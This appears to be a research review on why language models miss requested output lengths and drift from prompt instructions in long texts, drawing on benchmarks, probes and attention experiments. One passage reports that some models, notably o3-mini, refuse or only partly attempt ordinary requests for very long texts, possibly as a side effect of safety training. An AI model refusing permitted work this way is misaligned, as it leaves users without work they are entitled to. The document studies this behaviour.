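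Self-Lengthen builds each training text in pieces, so that it is longer than anything the model would write in one reply. This avoids a problem raised by Bai and colleagues, who had argued that training a model on its own text could not raise its length limit, because that text would have the same limit. Average output roughly doubled with each cycle, from about 1,000 words to about 8,000 after three. On a general knowledge test, Qwen2-7B's score hardly changed (from 72.9 to 72.5), but Llama-3.1-8B's fell by 2.7 points.

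Including long answers in the training data is not always enough to make a model write at length. In another experiment, Bai and colleagues collected 6,000 long texts from pre-training data and had a model write a request for each. After training on these pairs, GLM-4-9B still scored zero on length targets above 4,000 words. The researchers attributed this to messy web text and requests unlike those of real users.

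Quan and colleagues had more success with a similar method. They used 6,000 human-written texts and added a length to each request. On their own length test, Qwen2-7B rose from 3.4 to 58.3, close to the 60.5 it reached with Self-Lengthen. Llama-3.1-8B rose only to 18.5 and often repeated itself. The texts in the two studies also differed in quality, so we can't be sure how much the stated lengths mattered. But the results suggest that models need training on long answers paired with realistic requests, and that training on long text alone does little.

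### A default manner

Post-training also appears to give models a default style. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) traced this in OLMo 32B, whose developers have released its weights from each stage of training. They cut off 3,353 human-written short stories at four points, from 40% to 90% of the way through, and had each version of the model write the rest. Another neural network then turned each text into a list of numbers meant to represent its style rather than its content.

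The table gives the results for stories from *The New Yorker*. In preference training, the model learns from pairs of answers, one of which is marked as better. The last stage is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

| Training completed | Variation in style between stories (human = 1) | Distance from human style |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 6.03 | 0.25 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.84 | 0.41 |
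| Preference training | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The pre-trained model's style varied far more than the human authors' did, and the finished model's varied about half as much as theirs. The first drop partly reflects a change in the prompt, because the pre-trained model received only the story, while the others received it in a chat request with an instruction. Preference training had the clearest effect, because variation fell from 0.84 to 0.49 with no such change in the prompt.

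The original writers' style had little influence on the finished model, even though every prompt contained at least 40% of a story. Human stories from *The New Yorker* were up to 0.61 away from amateur stories on the distance scale, but the finished model's continuations of the different kinds of story were at most 0.01 apart. Li and colleagues found a less uniform loss of stylistic variety when they compared pre-trained and finished versions of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. They did not test whether readers notice the loss.

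*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* also supports this view. A pre-trained version of Llama 3.1 came closest to the range of styles in human writing, while an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3.5 turbo gave some very different texts nearly the same style. But pre-trained models are not always more varied. GPT-3.5 turbo in completion mode, which the benchmark treats as a base model, did well at a temperature of 1 but came second to last at a temperature of 0.

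Training can also make a model worse at varying its output when the prompt asks for variety. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested how well models make random choices with requested probabilities. In OLMo-2, the gap between the requested and actual probabilities grew at every stage of post-training, from 0.24 to 0.44 on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap. The test used simple choices, not prose.

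Punctuation gives a more direct test of whether instructions can override a model's habits. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) asked models for 1,000-word essays and counted the em dashes, the long dashes that many readers associate with AI writing. The table gives the number of em dashes per 1,000 words for four models.

| Model | No style instruction | Told to avoid headings, bullets, bold and lists | Also told to avoid em dashes |
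|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 11.5 | 8.2 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.7 | 4.8 | 1.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.5 | 0.2 | none |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | none |

A model can obey a ban on em dashes one choice at a time, without tracking the rest of the text. GPT-4.1 still uses almost four per 1,000 words under such a ban, which a strong habit explains better than poor tracking does. In a small test of only three essays, with 5,000 words requested for each, its rate under the ban was higher, at 6.97 per 1,000 words.

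Results from the other two models show that such habits are not permanent. Claude Opus 4.6 used em dashes heavily by default but stopped using them entirely when asked. GPT-5.4 used few even by default.

Freeburg traces the habit of using em dashes to web pages written in Markdown, a simple formatting code that uses dashes and asterisks, and argues that post-training then strengthens or weakens it. There is little evidence that the habit comes from Markdown. In the only direct comparison of a model before and after post-training, Llama 3.1 8B went from 0.49 em dashes per 1,000 words to none.

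### What the training rewards

Training that rewards preferred answers can also shift a model's default length. Bai and colleagues gave their GLM-4-9B model a further round of preference training that included 4,000 pairs of long texts. They chose the better text in each pair partly by how closely it matched the requested length. The model's score on requests for more than 4,000 words rose from 80.3 to 90.3.

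Most preference training doesn't score length so explicitly, but it may reward length anyway. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o grade the quality of texts from 20 models and told it to ignore whether the texts met their length targets. For half of the models, the correlation between a text's length and its grade was above 0.6. Longer texts may have been more informative. Still, a developer who used such grades to pick the preferred answers would train the model to write longer ones.

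For most of the models, the grades peaked at targets of 512 or 1,024 words and then fell slightly, so training on them would favour answers of medium length and probably not produce 8,000-word ones. This could help explain why models often write too much when the target is very short and too little when it is long. No experiment in these studies tests that link directly, and a model that cannot judge the length of its own text might make the same errors.

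### A higher ceiling without better aim

If models missed length targets only because their training lacked long examples, adding such examples should make them accurate at every length. In LIFEBENCH, Zhang and colleagues compared both LongWriter models with the ordinary chat versions. The table gives their Length Scores for exact targets.

| Model | 256 words | 1,024 words | 4,096 words | 8,192 words | All ten targets |
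|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, chat version | 62.6 | 32.8 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 38.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LongWriter | 44.9 | 20.5 | 31.2 | 26.1 | 31.9 |
| GLM-4-9B, chat version | 47.4 | 58.4 | 3.9 | 1.6 | 35.2 |
| GLM-4-9B, LongWriter | 39.7 | 30.3 | 45.5 | 33.7 | 37.4 |

At 8,192 words, the LongWriter models gain 22 and 32 points, but a score of 34 still corresponds to a text about 20% too short or 54% too long. At 1,024 words, both models do worse than the chat versions, and the LongWriter version of Llama missed the target length by 143% on average. A text can't be more than 100% too short, so some of its answers must have been far too long.

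The Llama version scores lower than the chat version at every target up to 1,024 words, which lowers its overall average. The long examples may not be the only cause, because the two versions also had different general post-training. Bai and colleagues compared models with the same general training and found little loss on short targets. However, their scoring is more lenient, giving 67 points to a text twice the requested length, while LIFEBENCH gives 14.

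The missing length targets that Chen and colleagues found in the LongWriter data may be part of the reason. If most of the long examples don't state a target, a model can learn from them that long answers are acceptable without learning how to hit a particular length.

Qwen2.5 can also write long outputs but struggles to hit an exact length. Quan and colleagues report that its developers used Self-Lengthen to raise its output from 1,000 words to 8,000. Yet in LIFEBENCH, Qwen2.5-7B missed exact targets of 4,096 words by 57% on average. Story lengths measured by Rajendhran and colleagues show that the strongest models of 2026 are well past the old 2,000-word ceiling. Longer training examples are a plausible cause, but developers seldom publish enough about their data to confirm it.

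### Refusals, and the part played by pre-training

Some models respond to a request for long text by saying they can't fulfil it. Zhang and colleagues searched for phrases such as "I'm unable to" and separated outright refusals, which had fewer than 100 words, from partial attempts. Both were negligible for targets up to 1,024 words. At 8,192 words, they together made up nearly half of each model's answers for o1-mini and o3-mini. Most of o3-mini's were outright refusals, while most of o1-mini's were partial attempts.

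Lack of ability can't be the main reason o3-mini fails at 8,192 words. It had the highest score of any model at 4,096 words (66.9), but at 8,192 its score fell to 16.7 and it missed the target by 66% on average. It very often refused requests for exactly 8,192 words, but when the request was for "at least" 8,192, its average shortfall was only 12%. Zhang and colleagues suspect the refusals are a side effect of safety training, which teaches models to decline certain requests, but they had no access to OpenAI's training data to check.

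Zhang and colleagues also tested four models that had only been pre-trained. Such models don't reliably treat a request as something to answer, so the researchers put demonstrations in the prompt. Asked for 8,192 words, the models wrote on average between 567 words (GLM-4-9B) and 1,090 (Llama-3.1-8B). They refused in 1% to 4% of cases and made partial attempts in 2% to 18%. They did worse than their chat versions, so post-training seems to have helped these models write long texts. The researchers conclude that the problem begins in pre-training, perhaps because the data contain too few long texts.

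Two other explanations are possible. The demonstrations may have been short, and the models could have copied their length. Or the models may have picked up chatbot habits during pre-training, since recent training data include text written by earlier models. A pre-trained model that apologises for a platform's word limit was presumably trained on many chatbot answers.

Fine-tuning can override much of what a model learns in pre-training. Bai and colleagues fine-tuned GLM-4-9B, the same pre-trained model that averaged 567 words in this test, and its longest outputs ranged from about 600 words to more than 10,000, depending on the fine-tuning data.

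## The view that the model cannot count what it has written

The LongWriter models learned to write more than 10,000 words, yet in LIFEBENCH they missed exact targets by 52% or more on average. A model can write a long text without having an accurate measure of how much it has written. To stop at 5,000 words, it has to give the end token a low probability at 3,000 words and a high one at 5,000. It can do this only if something in its internal state reliably distinguishes the two points.

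On this view, models miss length targets because they miscount what they have written. A model whose running count is too high stops early, and one whose count is too low writes too much. A fixed ceiling on length would explain only the outputs that are too short. If the view is right, a model should overestimate its length when it stops early and underestimate it when it writes too much, and giving it the true count should bring its output closer to the target.

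### What models report about their own length

Zhang and colleagues asked models to end each text by stating how many words they had actually written, not how many the user had requested. They used a 60-task subset of LIFEBENCH, with targets from 128 to 8,192 words, and compared these estimates with how far the texts missed their targets. At short targets, models tended to write more words than requested and report fewer than they had written. At long targets, they did the opposite. For most models, the reported number was closer to the target than the true length was.

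The direction of the errors fits the counting view. A model that has written 2,000 words but estimates 4,000 would stop far short of a 4,096-word target. But the target is also in the prompt, so a model could base a plausible number on it without measuring its text. GLM-4-9B's chat version seems to have done this. It reported the requested number however much it had written, although in the main test it missed 8,192-word targets by 87% on average.

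The most accurate reports came from o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and both modes of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Three of these four also had the highest Length Scores on exact targets. But they were among the strongest models in the test, so general ability could explain both results.

In another test, Zhang and colleagues told models to insert a marker after every 100 words. Most kept close to that interval when the target was short or medium. At longer targets some became inconsistent, and Qwen2.5-7B left anywhere from 50 to 800 words between markers. o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thinking mode stayed accurate at every length. Yet in the main test, which had no markers, the same Claude model missed 8,192-word targets by 38% on average. If it can measure out 100 words repeatedly, its misses on long targets must partly have another cause, perhaps difficulty adding up the intervals or finding enough to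 write.

### Estimates made without seeing the target

In *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B summarise US government reports, with a random target between 100 and 400 tokens for each summary. They then gave each of the 1,000 summaries back to the model that had written it and asked how many tokens it contained. This second prompt left out the target, so the model could not copy it as its answer.

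In all three models, the estimates were further off for longer summaries. The same happened when the researchers repeated the test with words and sentences. But they measured the error as a number of tokens, not as a share of the length, so larger errors do not necessarily mean that the models were proportionally worse at estimating longer summaries. A model that was always wrong by 15% would be off by 15 tokens on a 100-token summary and by 60 on a 400-token summary.

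They also found that models that estimated length better controlled it better. Of the two Qwen models, the one with more accurate estimates also came closer to its targets. A comparison within Llama-3.1-8B is more informative because it holds general ability constant. Llama estimated words much better than tokens, and it also followed word targets better, with an average error of 33 words against 109 tokens. But Llama may have seen few token counts in training and may therefore handle that unit badly, which would worsen both its estimates and its control even if neither depended on the other.

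### Supplying the count from outside

Xiao and colleagues then supplied the missing count. Their method needs no training and works as follows:

1. The prompt gives the target and explains that a tool can report the length so far.
2. The model writes until the software detects the end of a sentence.
3. The software pauses the model, counts the text, and inserts a short tag with the running total.
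4. The model continues with the tag now part of its context, and the cycle repeats until it produces the end token.

The model's output still determines when the text ends, since the software neither blocks nor forces the end token. The table shows the average error on government reports, without and with the counter. The targets were 100 to 400 words, 100 to 400 tokens, or 5 to 30 sentences.

| Model | Error in words | Error in tokens | Error in sentences |
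|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 60.6 → 21.2 | 52.0 → 22.8 | 3.83 → 0.57 |
| Qwen3-4B | 70.7 → 32.0 | 58.2 → 61.3 | 15.85 → 1.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.8 → 16.2 | 108.7 → 33.9 | 2.94 → 0.25 |

For Qwen3-8B, the word-count error falls from about 24% of the average target to 8%, and the share of summaries within ten words of the target rises from 6% to 48%. Another model's grade for the summaries' quality hardly changes (4.95 and 4.93 out of 5).

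The exception is Qwen3-4B with token targets. More of its summaries came within ten tokens of the target (21%, up from 12%), but its average error rose, so others must have missed it by much more. Qwen3-8B's average error also did not improve when it answered general questions to a token target. It stayed at about 60 tokens, and the quality grade fell from 7.8 to 6.8 out of 10.

This experiment is stronger evidence than the estimation study. A correlation between good estimates and good control could be caused by a third factor, such as a model's general ability or its familiarity with a unit. In this experiment, the same model writes the same kind of summary for the same targets, with and without the counter, so a difference between models cannot explain the improvement.

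But the tag appears after every sentence, so as well as supplying a count, it keeps reminding the model that length matters. None of the five methods that Xiao and colleagues compared inserted a reminder without a count, which would help separate the two effects. A false count would be an even better test. If the tag showed 300 words when the text had 200, and the model then stopped correspondingly early, the number itself would have to be responsible.

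Giving a model an accurate count isn't always enough to make it hit the target, at least for small models. With sentence targets, the tag gives the exact total at each point where the model could reasonably stop, so the model only has to stop when the total equals the target. Qwen3-8B did so in 79% of its summaries, and Qwen3-4B in only 48%.

None of the word targets exceeded 400, a length all three models can easily write, so the lack of a count may well be the main obstacle there. At 5,000 words, a model also has to keep the end token improbable through hundreds of sentences and find enough material to fill them, and a running total does neither. Miscounting is also unlikely to explain the largest misses. In LIFEBENCH, GPT-4o missed 8,192-word targets by 86% on average. For a counting error to explain a typical miss of that size, the model would have to count about 1,100 words as more than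 8,000.

### Why a running total is hard to keep

A language model's input contains no word count. The model receives text as a sequence of tokens, each represented by a number that does not show how many letters the token has or whether it completes a word. A common word is usually one token, while a rare name may take several. An ordinary program would keep a total in memory and add one for each word, but a language model has to work out the total again at each step from the text so far and its own earlier computations.

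Attention is poorly suited to counting because its weights add up to one. It therefore produces an average, and the average of 200 identical items is the same as the average of 100. A model can get round this by also attending to a fixed reference point, such as the first token of the answer. If it spreads its weight evenly over that point and n other tokens, the reference point gets a share of 1/(n + 1), which shrinks as the text grows. The share falls from 0.091 to 0.048 between 10 and 20 tokens, which is easy to detect, but only from 0.00025 to 0.00020 between 4,000 and 5,000 tokens.

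Models also receive information about position, and an approximate count would be enough for most users. *Length Representations in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the output of attention in a model's second layer closely tracks how many tokens the model has generated. English takes roughly 1.3 tokens per word, so a model that kept track of its tokens could aim for 5,000 words by stopping at 6,500 tokens. If the ratio varied between 1.2 and 1.4, the text would have between about 4,600 and 5,400 words, which is within about 8% of the target. Most models in LIFEBENCH missed by far more at that length.

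In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied a case in which a model counts well. Some documents, such as old emails and court rulings, break every line before it exceeds a fixed width. To continue such a text, a model has to predict where each line ends. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model usually put the breaks in the right places, although no instruction stated the width.

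The model's internal representation of each token includes the token's length in characters. Several attention heads, each with its own weights, combine these lengths into a count for the current line. Just after a line break, a head puts its weight on the break. Further along the line, it spreads its weight over recent tokens. The heads switch at different distances, so together they indicate how many tokens the line contains. In effect, the model multiplies that number by an average token length of about four characters, then corrects for unusually long or short tokens. Other heads compare the result with the width of earlier lines to estimate the remaining space. If the likely next word does not fit, the model breaks the line.

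Gurnee and colleagues confirmed that the model uses this count by replacing its internal representation at the end of a 42-character line with those for other lengths. The model's prediction of a line break changed accordingly. They also disturbed the count by inserting "@@", which marks positions in some computer code. Attention heads that normally attend to the previous line break then attended partly to the inserted characters, and the model became less likely to break the line.

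So a language model can learn to keep a running total that appears nowhere in its input. But tracking the length of a line is much easier than tracking the length of a report. The count restarts at every line break and never has to exceed 150 characters. Even in that range, a probe that read the count from the model's internal state was typically off by about five characters, and the representation became less precise as the count rose. Models also get constant practice at this task when they train on wrapped text, because every line break shows whether their prediction was right. Few documents include their word count, so models get much less practice at counting words over thousands of tokens.

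Some recent models must have a usable estimate of length at that scale. In the test by Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra wrote far more than 3,000 words without a limit, but with the limit, the lengths of its 50 briefs differed by at most 360 words. It could hardly have kept to such a narrow range without some way to judge length, either while writing or when planning beforehand.

### Having the information and using it

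Two quantities matter for hitting a length target: how much the model has written so far and how long it will make the whole answer. A model could represent either of them.

Evidence that models plan the length of an answer comes from probes of their internal states, which can predict the length before the model writes the answer. Dong and colleagues asked models to estimate, in tokens, how long their answer to a question would be. Chat models' estimates were only weakly related to the true lengths, and those of models without post-training were almost unrelated. Probes of the same models predicted length far better. The comparison may slightly understate what the models can report, since tokens are an unfamiliar unit for them, but it suggests that their internal states contain information about length that they cannot report. *Predicting LLM Output Length via Entropy-Guided Representations*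 (2026) similarly found that a model's internal state predicts answer length better than a separate prediction system does.

A probe can succeed without detecting a plan. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) points out that in some reasoning tasks, solution length is proportional to input length, which the model can read directly from the prompt. In the same study, internal states generally revealed little about the reasoning ahead, even over the next eight tokens. Merzouk and colleagues' earlier result raises the same doubt, because prompt features alone gave about half of a probe's improvement.

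Interventions, such as the one Merzouk and colleagues made along their probe's direction, avoid this problem. *Length Representations in Large Language Models* reports another, in which scaling the hidden units most closely related to length up or down changed the length of the output without making it less informative. Some of these units also became more active when the prompt specified a length. So at least part of the information about length affects how much a model writes, and a length instruction influences that information.

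Models may miss their targets because they plan the wrong length from the start. A model asked for 8,192 words might plan its usual 2,000 and carry out that plan accurately, in which case the error would come from training habits rather than an inability to count. Dong and colleagues put no length targets in the prompts for their probes, so their results cannot show whether this happens.

Alternatively, a model could have a fairly accurate running count that has too little effect on the end token. *LARFT* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with LIFEBENCH, offers some evidence for this. The researchers could read the length of a finished text from Qwen2.5-7B's internal state at the last token, as early as the second layer. They then trained four small models to count the words in a text. If the models only lacked a count, and the training did improve their counting,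 they should have become better at following length instructions. Their Length Scores hardly changed, going from 46.0 to 46.8 for Qwen2.5-3B and from 40.9 to 40.7 for Llama-3.2-3B. The counting practice helped only after reinforcement learning had also rewarded the models for meeting length targets.

This seems to conflict with the experiment by Xiao and colleagues, in which a count improved control without any training. The form of the count could explain the difference. Their tag puts the total into the text as a number, the prompt also gives the target as a number, and chat models are well trained to compare written numbers. A count in the internal state may be clear enough for a probe to read but have little effect on when the model stops.

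### Counting in the working notes

A reasoning model can write a count of its words in its working notes, where the count can influence later tokens. Zhang and colleagues examined how Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thinking mode did this when they asked it to rewrite a short story in 16, 1,024 and 8,192 words.

When asked for 16 words, the model drafted a sentence and numbered every word. One draft seemed to reach 16 only because the model had numbered the full stop. It corrected the count and replaced one word, which still left 15. It then added more detail and reached exactly 16, with notes that ran to 466 words.

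When asked for 1,024 words, the model drafted a story that was too long, trimmed it, and wrote a word count after each sentence or short group of sentences. Many of these counts were wrong. For example, it counted six words in "Sarah and I exchanged glances", which has five, and 19 in a passage of 23. At most four of the first twelve counts were correct, depending on how one counts hyphenated words. Some were too high and others too low, so the twelve still added up to 162 words, within about five of the true total. The model went through the whole story more than once before it settled on a total of exactly 1,024. Its notes came to 5,910 words, nearly six times the length of the story.

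The same procedure would be impractical for a long report. At that ratio, an 8,192-word text would need about 47,000 words of notes. The notes and text together would take roughly 72,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 that Zhang and colleagues list as the model's maximum output. They report that drafting and counting only partly solves the problem for short targets and fails for long ones.

The model's average scores do not quite match that description. On 16-word targets, the thinking mode did no better than the standard mode (58.0 against 58.5). It gained most at 2,048 words and above, scoring 10 to 12 points higher, although it still scored only 36 at 8,192 words. Counting every word is least practical at those lengths, so the gains probably came from something else, such as planning the word count of each part.

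## The view that the prompt's influence fades as the text grows

An instruction may lose influence as the text grows. It stays in the prompt, and models can often recite an instruction they are breaking, but a growing amount of the model's own text also influences what it writes next. As the instruction's effect weakens, the model returns to its default length, format and style. This could explain why a report that begins in short sentences ends in long ones. Losing count can make a model miss a length target, but it doesn't explain that change, because keeping a sentence short doesn't require keeping count across the whole text.

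If this view is right, adherence should start high and fall as the text grows, and strengthening the prompt should restore it. The view could apply to any constraint, but it does little to explain why a model would break one from the first line.

### Drift in conversations

The idea comes from research on chatbots. Developers usually put their instructions in a system prompt, a message that the model receives before the user's first one. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested how long models keep following such instructions. They wrote 100 system prompts, such as "Always reply in French", each with a short program to score how well a reply followed it. They then had two copies of the same model, with different system prompts, exchange messages for eight rounds. To check one copy at a given round, they replaced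 the message it was about to answer with a test question and scored the reply.

Over 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B's average adherence fell markedly within the eight rounds. GPT-3.5 did better, but its score still dropped by 10%. LLaMA2 also began to follow the other copy's system prompt, although it had seen only that copy's messages.

Li and colleagues suspected that attention was responsible. They measured the share of attention weight on the system prompt in one head of the smaller LLaMA2-7B and found that it fell over the conversation, which they called attention decay. Their remedy, split-softmax, raises this share at every step from π to πᵏ, where k is between 0 and 1, and scales down the weights of all other tokens so that the total stays at 1. With k = 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%.

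They compared split-softmax with two alternatives. One repeats the system prompt before the user's messages. The other runs the model with and without the system prompt and exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. With all three methods, stronger settings made the model follow the system prompt more closely but lowered its score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects. For the same drop in MMLU score, split-softmax did at least as well as the others overall, though repetition worked better late in the conversation.

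These results may not carry over to a single long text. The system prompt's share of attention hardly changed while the language model was writing an answer, but dropped between turns, when new messages arrived from the other speaker. Li and colleagues offer an explanation based on a simplified mathematical model, in which the tokens the language model generates stay close to the directions that the prompt's tokens already span, while outside messages add new directions. A 20-section report is a single answer, so on this evidence the prompt should keep its share of attention throughout. But each conversation had to fit in 4,096 tokens, so the answers were far shorter than a 5,000-word report.

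### How fast the prompt's effect shrinks

Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured the prompt's effect within one continuous text. Xiang followed two different prompts, which may differ in only one word, with the same human-written passage and compared the model's internal states along that passage. Because the passage is the same, any difference between the states must come from the prompts. If the model continued each prompt freely, it would produce two different texts, and the difference could come from those texts instead.

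A simple calculation shows why this difference might shrink. Suppose a model spreads its attention evenly over all earlier tokens. If the prompt has P tokens and the text so far has t, the prompt's share is:

share = P / (P + t)

A 50-token prompt gets 50% of the attention after the model has written 50 tokens, 10% after 450 and 1% after about 5,000. At the end of a 5,000-word report, it gets 0.8%.

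The prompt can also have an indirect effect, which Xiang calls relay. Early tokens of the text absorb information from the prompt, and later tokens pick it up from them. Xiang proves a limit on the combined effect of both routes. In a model with L layers, the difference between the final internal states after t tokens is at most:

C × P × (L + ln t)ᴸ⁻¹ / t

Here P is the length of the longer prompt, and C depends on the model but not on the prompt or the text. The limit is divided by t because the prompt's share of attention falls as the text grows. The logarithm accounts for relay, which slows the decline but can't prevent it, so the limit still approaches zero.

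The theorem requires that the scores that determine attention weights stay within fixed bounds however long the text gets, and that the numbers representing each token not shrink almost to nothing before the model rescales them. Most current designs guarantee the first condition. Xiang checked the second on the texts in the study but did not prove it in general. The theorem doesn't cover some proposed designs that raise attention scores as the text grows, and Xiang expects the prompt's influence to last longer in them.

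For trained models, the theorem's limit is too loose to be informative about texts of realistic length. An attention weight grows exponentially with its score, so a model can strongly favour some tokens over others. A score advantage of 4.6 multiplies a token's weight by 100, which would give a 50-token prompt half of the attention even after 5,000 further tokens. In the early layers of a trained model with 160 million parameters, the highest and lowest scores typically differed by 17 or 18, which makes the largest weight more than ten million times the smallest. The theorem becomes informative only when the text is much longer than the prompt multiplied by that factor, which for a 50-token prompt means at least hundreds of millions of tokens.

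The measurements therefore matter more than the theorem. Xiang found that the difference shrinks roughly in proportion to t^(−α), where t is the token position. The exponent α would approach 1 if attention were spread evenly and there were no relay, but in trained models it was about 0.55 to 0.7 beyond the first few layers. At α = 0.6, the difference at token 1,024 is about 8% of what it was at token 16 (64^(−0.6) ≈ 0.08).

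The table compares models before training, when their weights are random, with the same models after training. The last column assumes that the exponent stays constant between tokens 16 and 1,024, which is only approximately true.

| Model | Exponent in the last layer (untrained → trained) | Difference remaining at token 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.36 → 0.66 | 22% → 6% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.33 → 0.58 | 25% → 9% |
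| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.18 → 0.58 | 47% → 9% |

Training makes the prompt's effect fade faster. In untrained Pythia-160M, relay accounted for most of the effect that remained late in the text, and training weakened relay within about the first billion tokens. When Xiang shuffled the sentences in the passages, the deeper layers of the trained models kept the prompt's effect somewhat longer. Coherent text may give a model useful recent material to attend to instead of the prompt, though Xiang did not test this.

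The rate of fading depended little on how different the prompts were. In Pythia-160M, the difference between two unrelated sentences faded as quickly as the difference between two sentences that were identical except for one word.

These rates may not apply directly to a long report. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and no chat training, and the passages were no longer than about 2,000 tokens. Xiang got similar exponents in a preliminary test with text that the model had written itself, but the main test used Wikipedia passages unrelated to the prompts, so the prompts were no help in predicting the text. In a report with numbered sections, the prompt is relevant at every new heading, so the instruction's influence may fade more slowly.

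The timing of the fade doesn't match the best evidence on drift either. With an exponent of 0.6, the difference shrinks by about a third every time the text doubles in length, so less than 4% of the difference at token 16 would remain by token 4,000. But in Wu and colleagues' tests, accuracy on instructions for particular sections began to fall only after about 4,000 tokens. Either those instructions fade more slowly than Xiang's prompts, or a small remaining effect is enough to guide a model.

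The prompt's share of attention could stay constant while its effect shrinks. This could explain another apparent conflict, between Xiang's results and the steady attention that Li and colleagues saw within each answer. Xiang measured the prompt's effect on the internal state and found that attention weights are a poor guide to it. In trained models, much of the weight goes to tokens such as the first one, which carry no information specific to the prompt.

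### Adding attention to the prompt

To test whether the falling share causes the fading, Xiang increased the attention scores of the prompt's tokens by an amount that grows with the length of the text. At full strength, this cancels the fall for a model with evenly spread attention. In trained Pythia-160M, it lowered the exponent in the last layer from 0.65 to 0.25, which would leave about 35% of the difference at token 1,024 instead of 7%. It also raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 16%. As a control, Xiang gave the same boost to the opening of the passage instead of the prompt, which lowered the exponent only to 0.53.

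Xiang then tested the boost on an actual instruction. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small chat model, wrote texts of 2,048 tokens with the system prompt "answer only in French". The share of texts entirely in French rose from 31% without the boost to 94% with the boost at half strength. For the larger Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, it rose from 84% to between 94% and 100%, depending on the boost. This is the strongest evidence that attention to the prompt affects adherence in a single long answer, because the prompt and the weights stayed the same.

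It is weaker evidence that fading attention causes the failures. With the 1.5B model, a constant boost worked as well as one that grew with the text and had the same average size. Xiang concludes that the extra attention helps however it is spread over the text. Such a boost could also help a model that had given the instruction too little weight from the start. The comparison doesn't rule out fading, though, since a constant boost also raises attention late in the text.

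As a side effect, the boost raised the share of the 1.5B model's texts that contained discussion of the instruction in their second half from 19% to between 56% and 69%. This was partly because the test forced every text to the full length, and much of this discussion was filler after the story had ended.

In conversations of eight turns, where replies could end naturally, such echoes stayed at their usual level in later turns. The share of conversations entirely in French rose from 78% to between 84% and 91%. Xiang ran only 32 conversations per setting, so this smaller gain could be due to chance.

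### Attention before early stops and skipped sections

He et al., whose models failed every request for more than 50 sections, looked for signs that the prompt's influence faded within failed outputs. They asked Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B for a diary with 40 sections and recorded, at each token, the average attention to the prompt words that stated the constraints. In both models, this attention jumped at the start of each new section. This suggests that the models draw on the instruction when it is relevant. An average over the whole text would hide this pattern.

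In Qwen2.5-3B, the jumps stopped after about 1,500 tokens, attention to the constraints fell almost to zero, and the text became repetitive. This fits the view that the prompt loses influence, although the fall was sudden. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, attention to the constraints rose unusually high around token 750, and the model then skipped from an early section to the last one. If fading had caused this failure, attention should have been low beforehand.

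He and colleagues call this evidence correlational and say that other causes, such as the lengths of texts in the training data, may contribute. The failure could also have caused the change in attention. A model that repeats its last few sentences needs only recent text, so its attention to the prompt would fall. A model that jumps to section 40 has to get the number 40 from the prompt, which might explain the large rise in Qwen2.5-7B.

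In *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026) tested whether low attention to the prompt is a sign that a text is going wrong. They had OPT-2.7B, an older small model, answer 7,405 questions, then tried to identify the most repetitive quarter of its outputs. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, low attention scored only 0.31, which means that attention to the prompt tended to be higher in the repetitive outputs than in the rest. Two other signals did much better: the model's uncertainty about the next token (0.95) and the change in its internal state since the prompt (0.93). The result is a reason not to treat low attention to the prompt as a sign of failure, although the outputs had at most 120 tokens and repetition is only one kind of failure.

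He and colleagues also attribute early stops to context overflow, where the text grows so long that the prompt no longer fits in the context window. Their own measurements make this unlikely. On the 100-section task, Qwen2.5-1.5B stopped after 142 words on average and Llama-3.1-8B after 350. Even DeepSeek-V3's longer texts were only about 2,400 tokens, so the prompt was almost certainly still in the window.

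Gradual fading doesn't easily explain a stop after 142 words either. A learned habit of giving short answers explains it better. Attention decay can't be the only cause, because Falcon3-Mamba-7B, which doesn't use attention, also fell far short. But a model of that type can lose information about the prompt in a different way, because it compresses all the preceding text into a fixed-size memory.

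### The model's own text as an example

By word 4,000 of the report, the prompt contains one request for short sentences, while the text contains hundreds of sentences the model has already written. Because pre-training teaches a model to continue text, those sentences may work like demonstrations. They support the instruction as long as they are short, but once a few long ones appear, the text also contains examples of breaking it, and further lapses become more likely.

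This could explain how LLaMA2 came to follow a system prompt it had never seen. The other copy's messages showed the behaviour, and LLaMA2 picked it up from them.

Xiang found a similar effect with language. Small models wrote freely from pairs of prompts, and a simple classifier used the words of each text to predict which prompt had produced it. After 512 tokens, it could no longer distinguish prompts that differed in detail, phrasing or genre. It could still distinguish prompts in different languages 81% to 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But when both prompts were followed by the same text, the effect of their language on the model's internal state faded about as fast as the effect of a one-word change. A text that starts in French therefore seems to stay in French mainly because of the French already written. Some texts did switch language, and in Qwen most of these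 switched to Chinese, which Xiang describes as the model's dominant mode.

By the same reasoning, a text can sustain any constraint visible throughout it, such as short sentences or numbered headings. The model still depends on the prompt for an instruction to mention a particular law in section 7, because nothing in the first six sections reveals that instruction.

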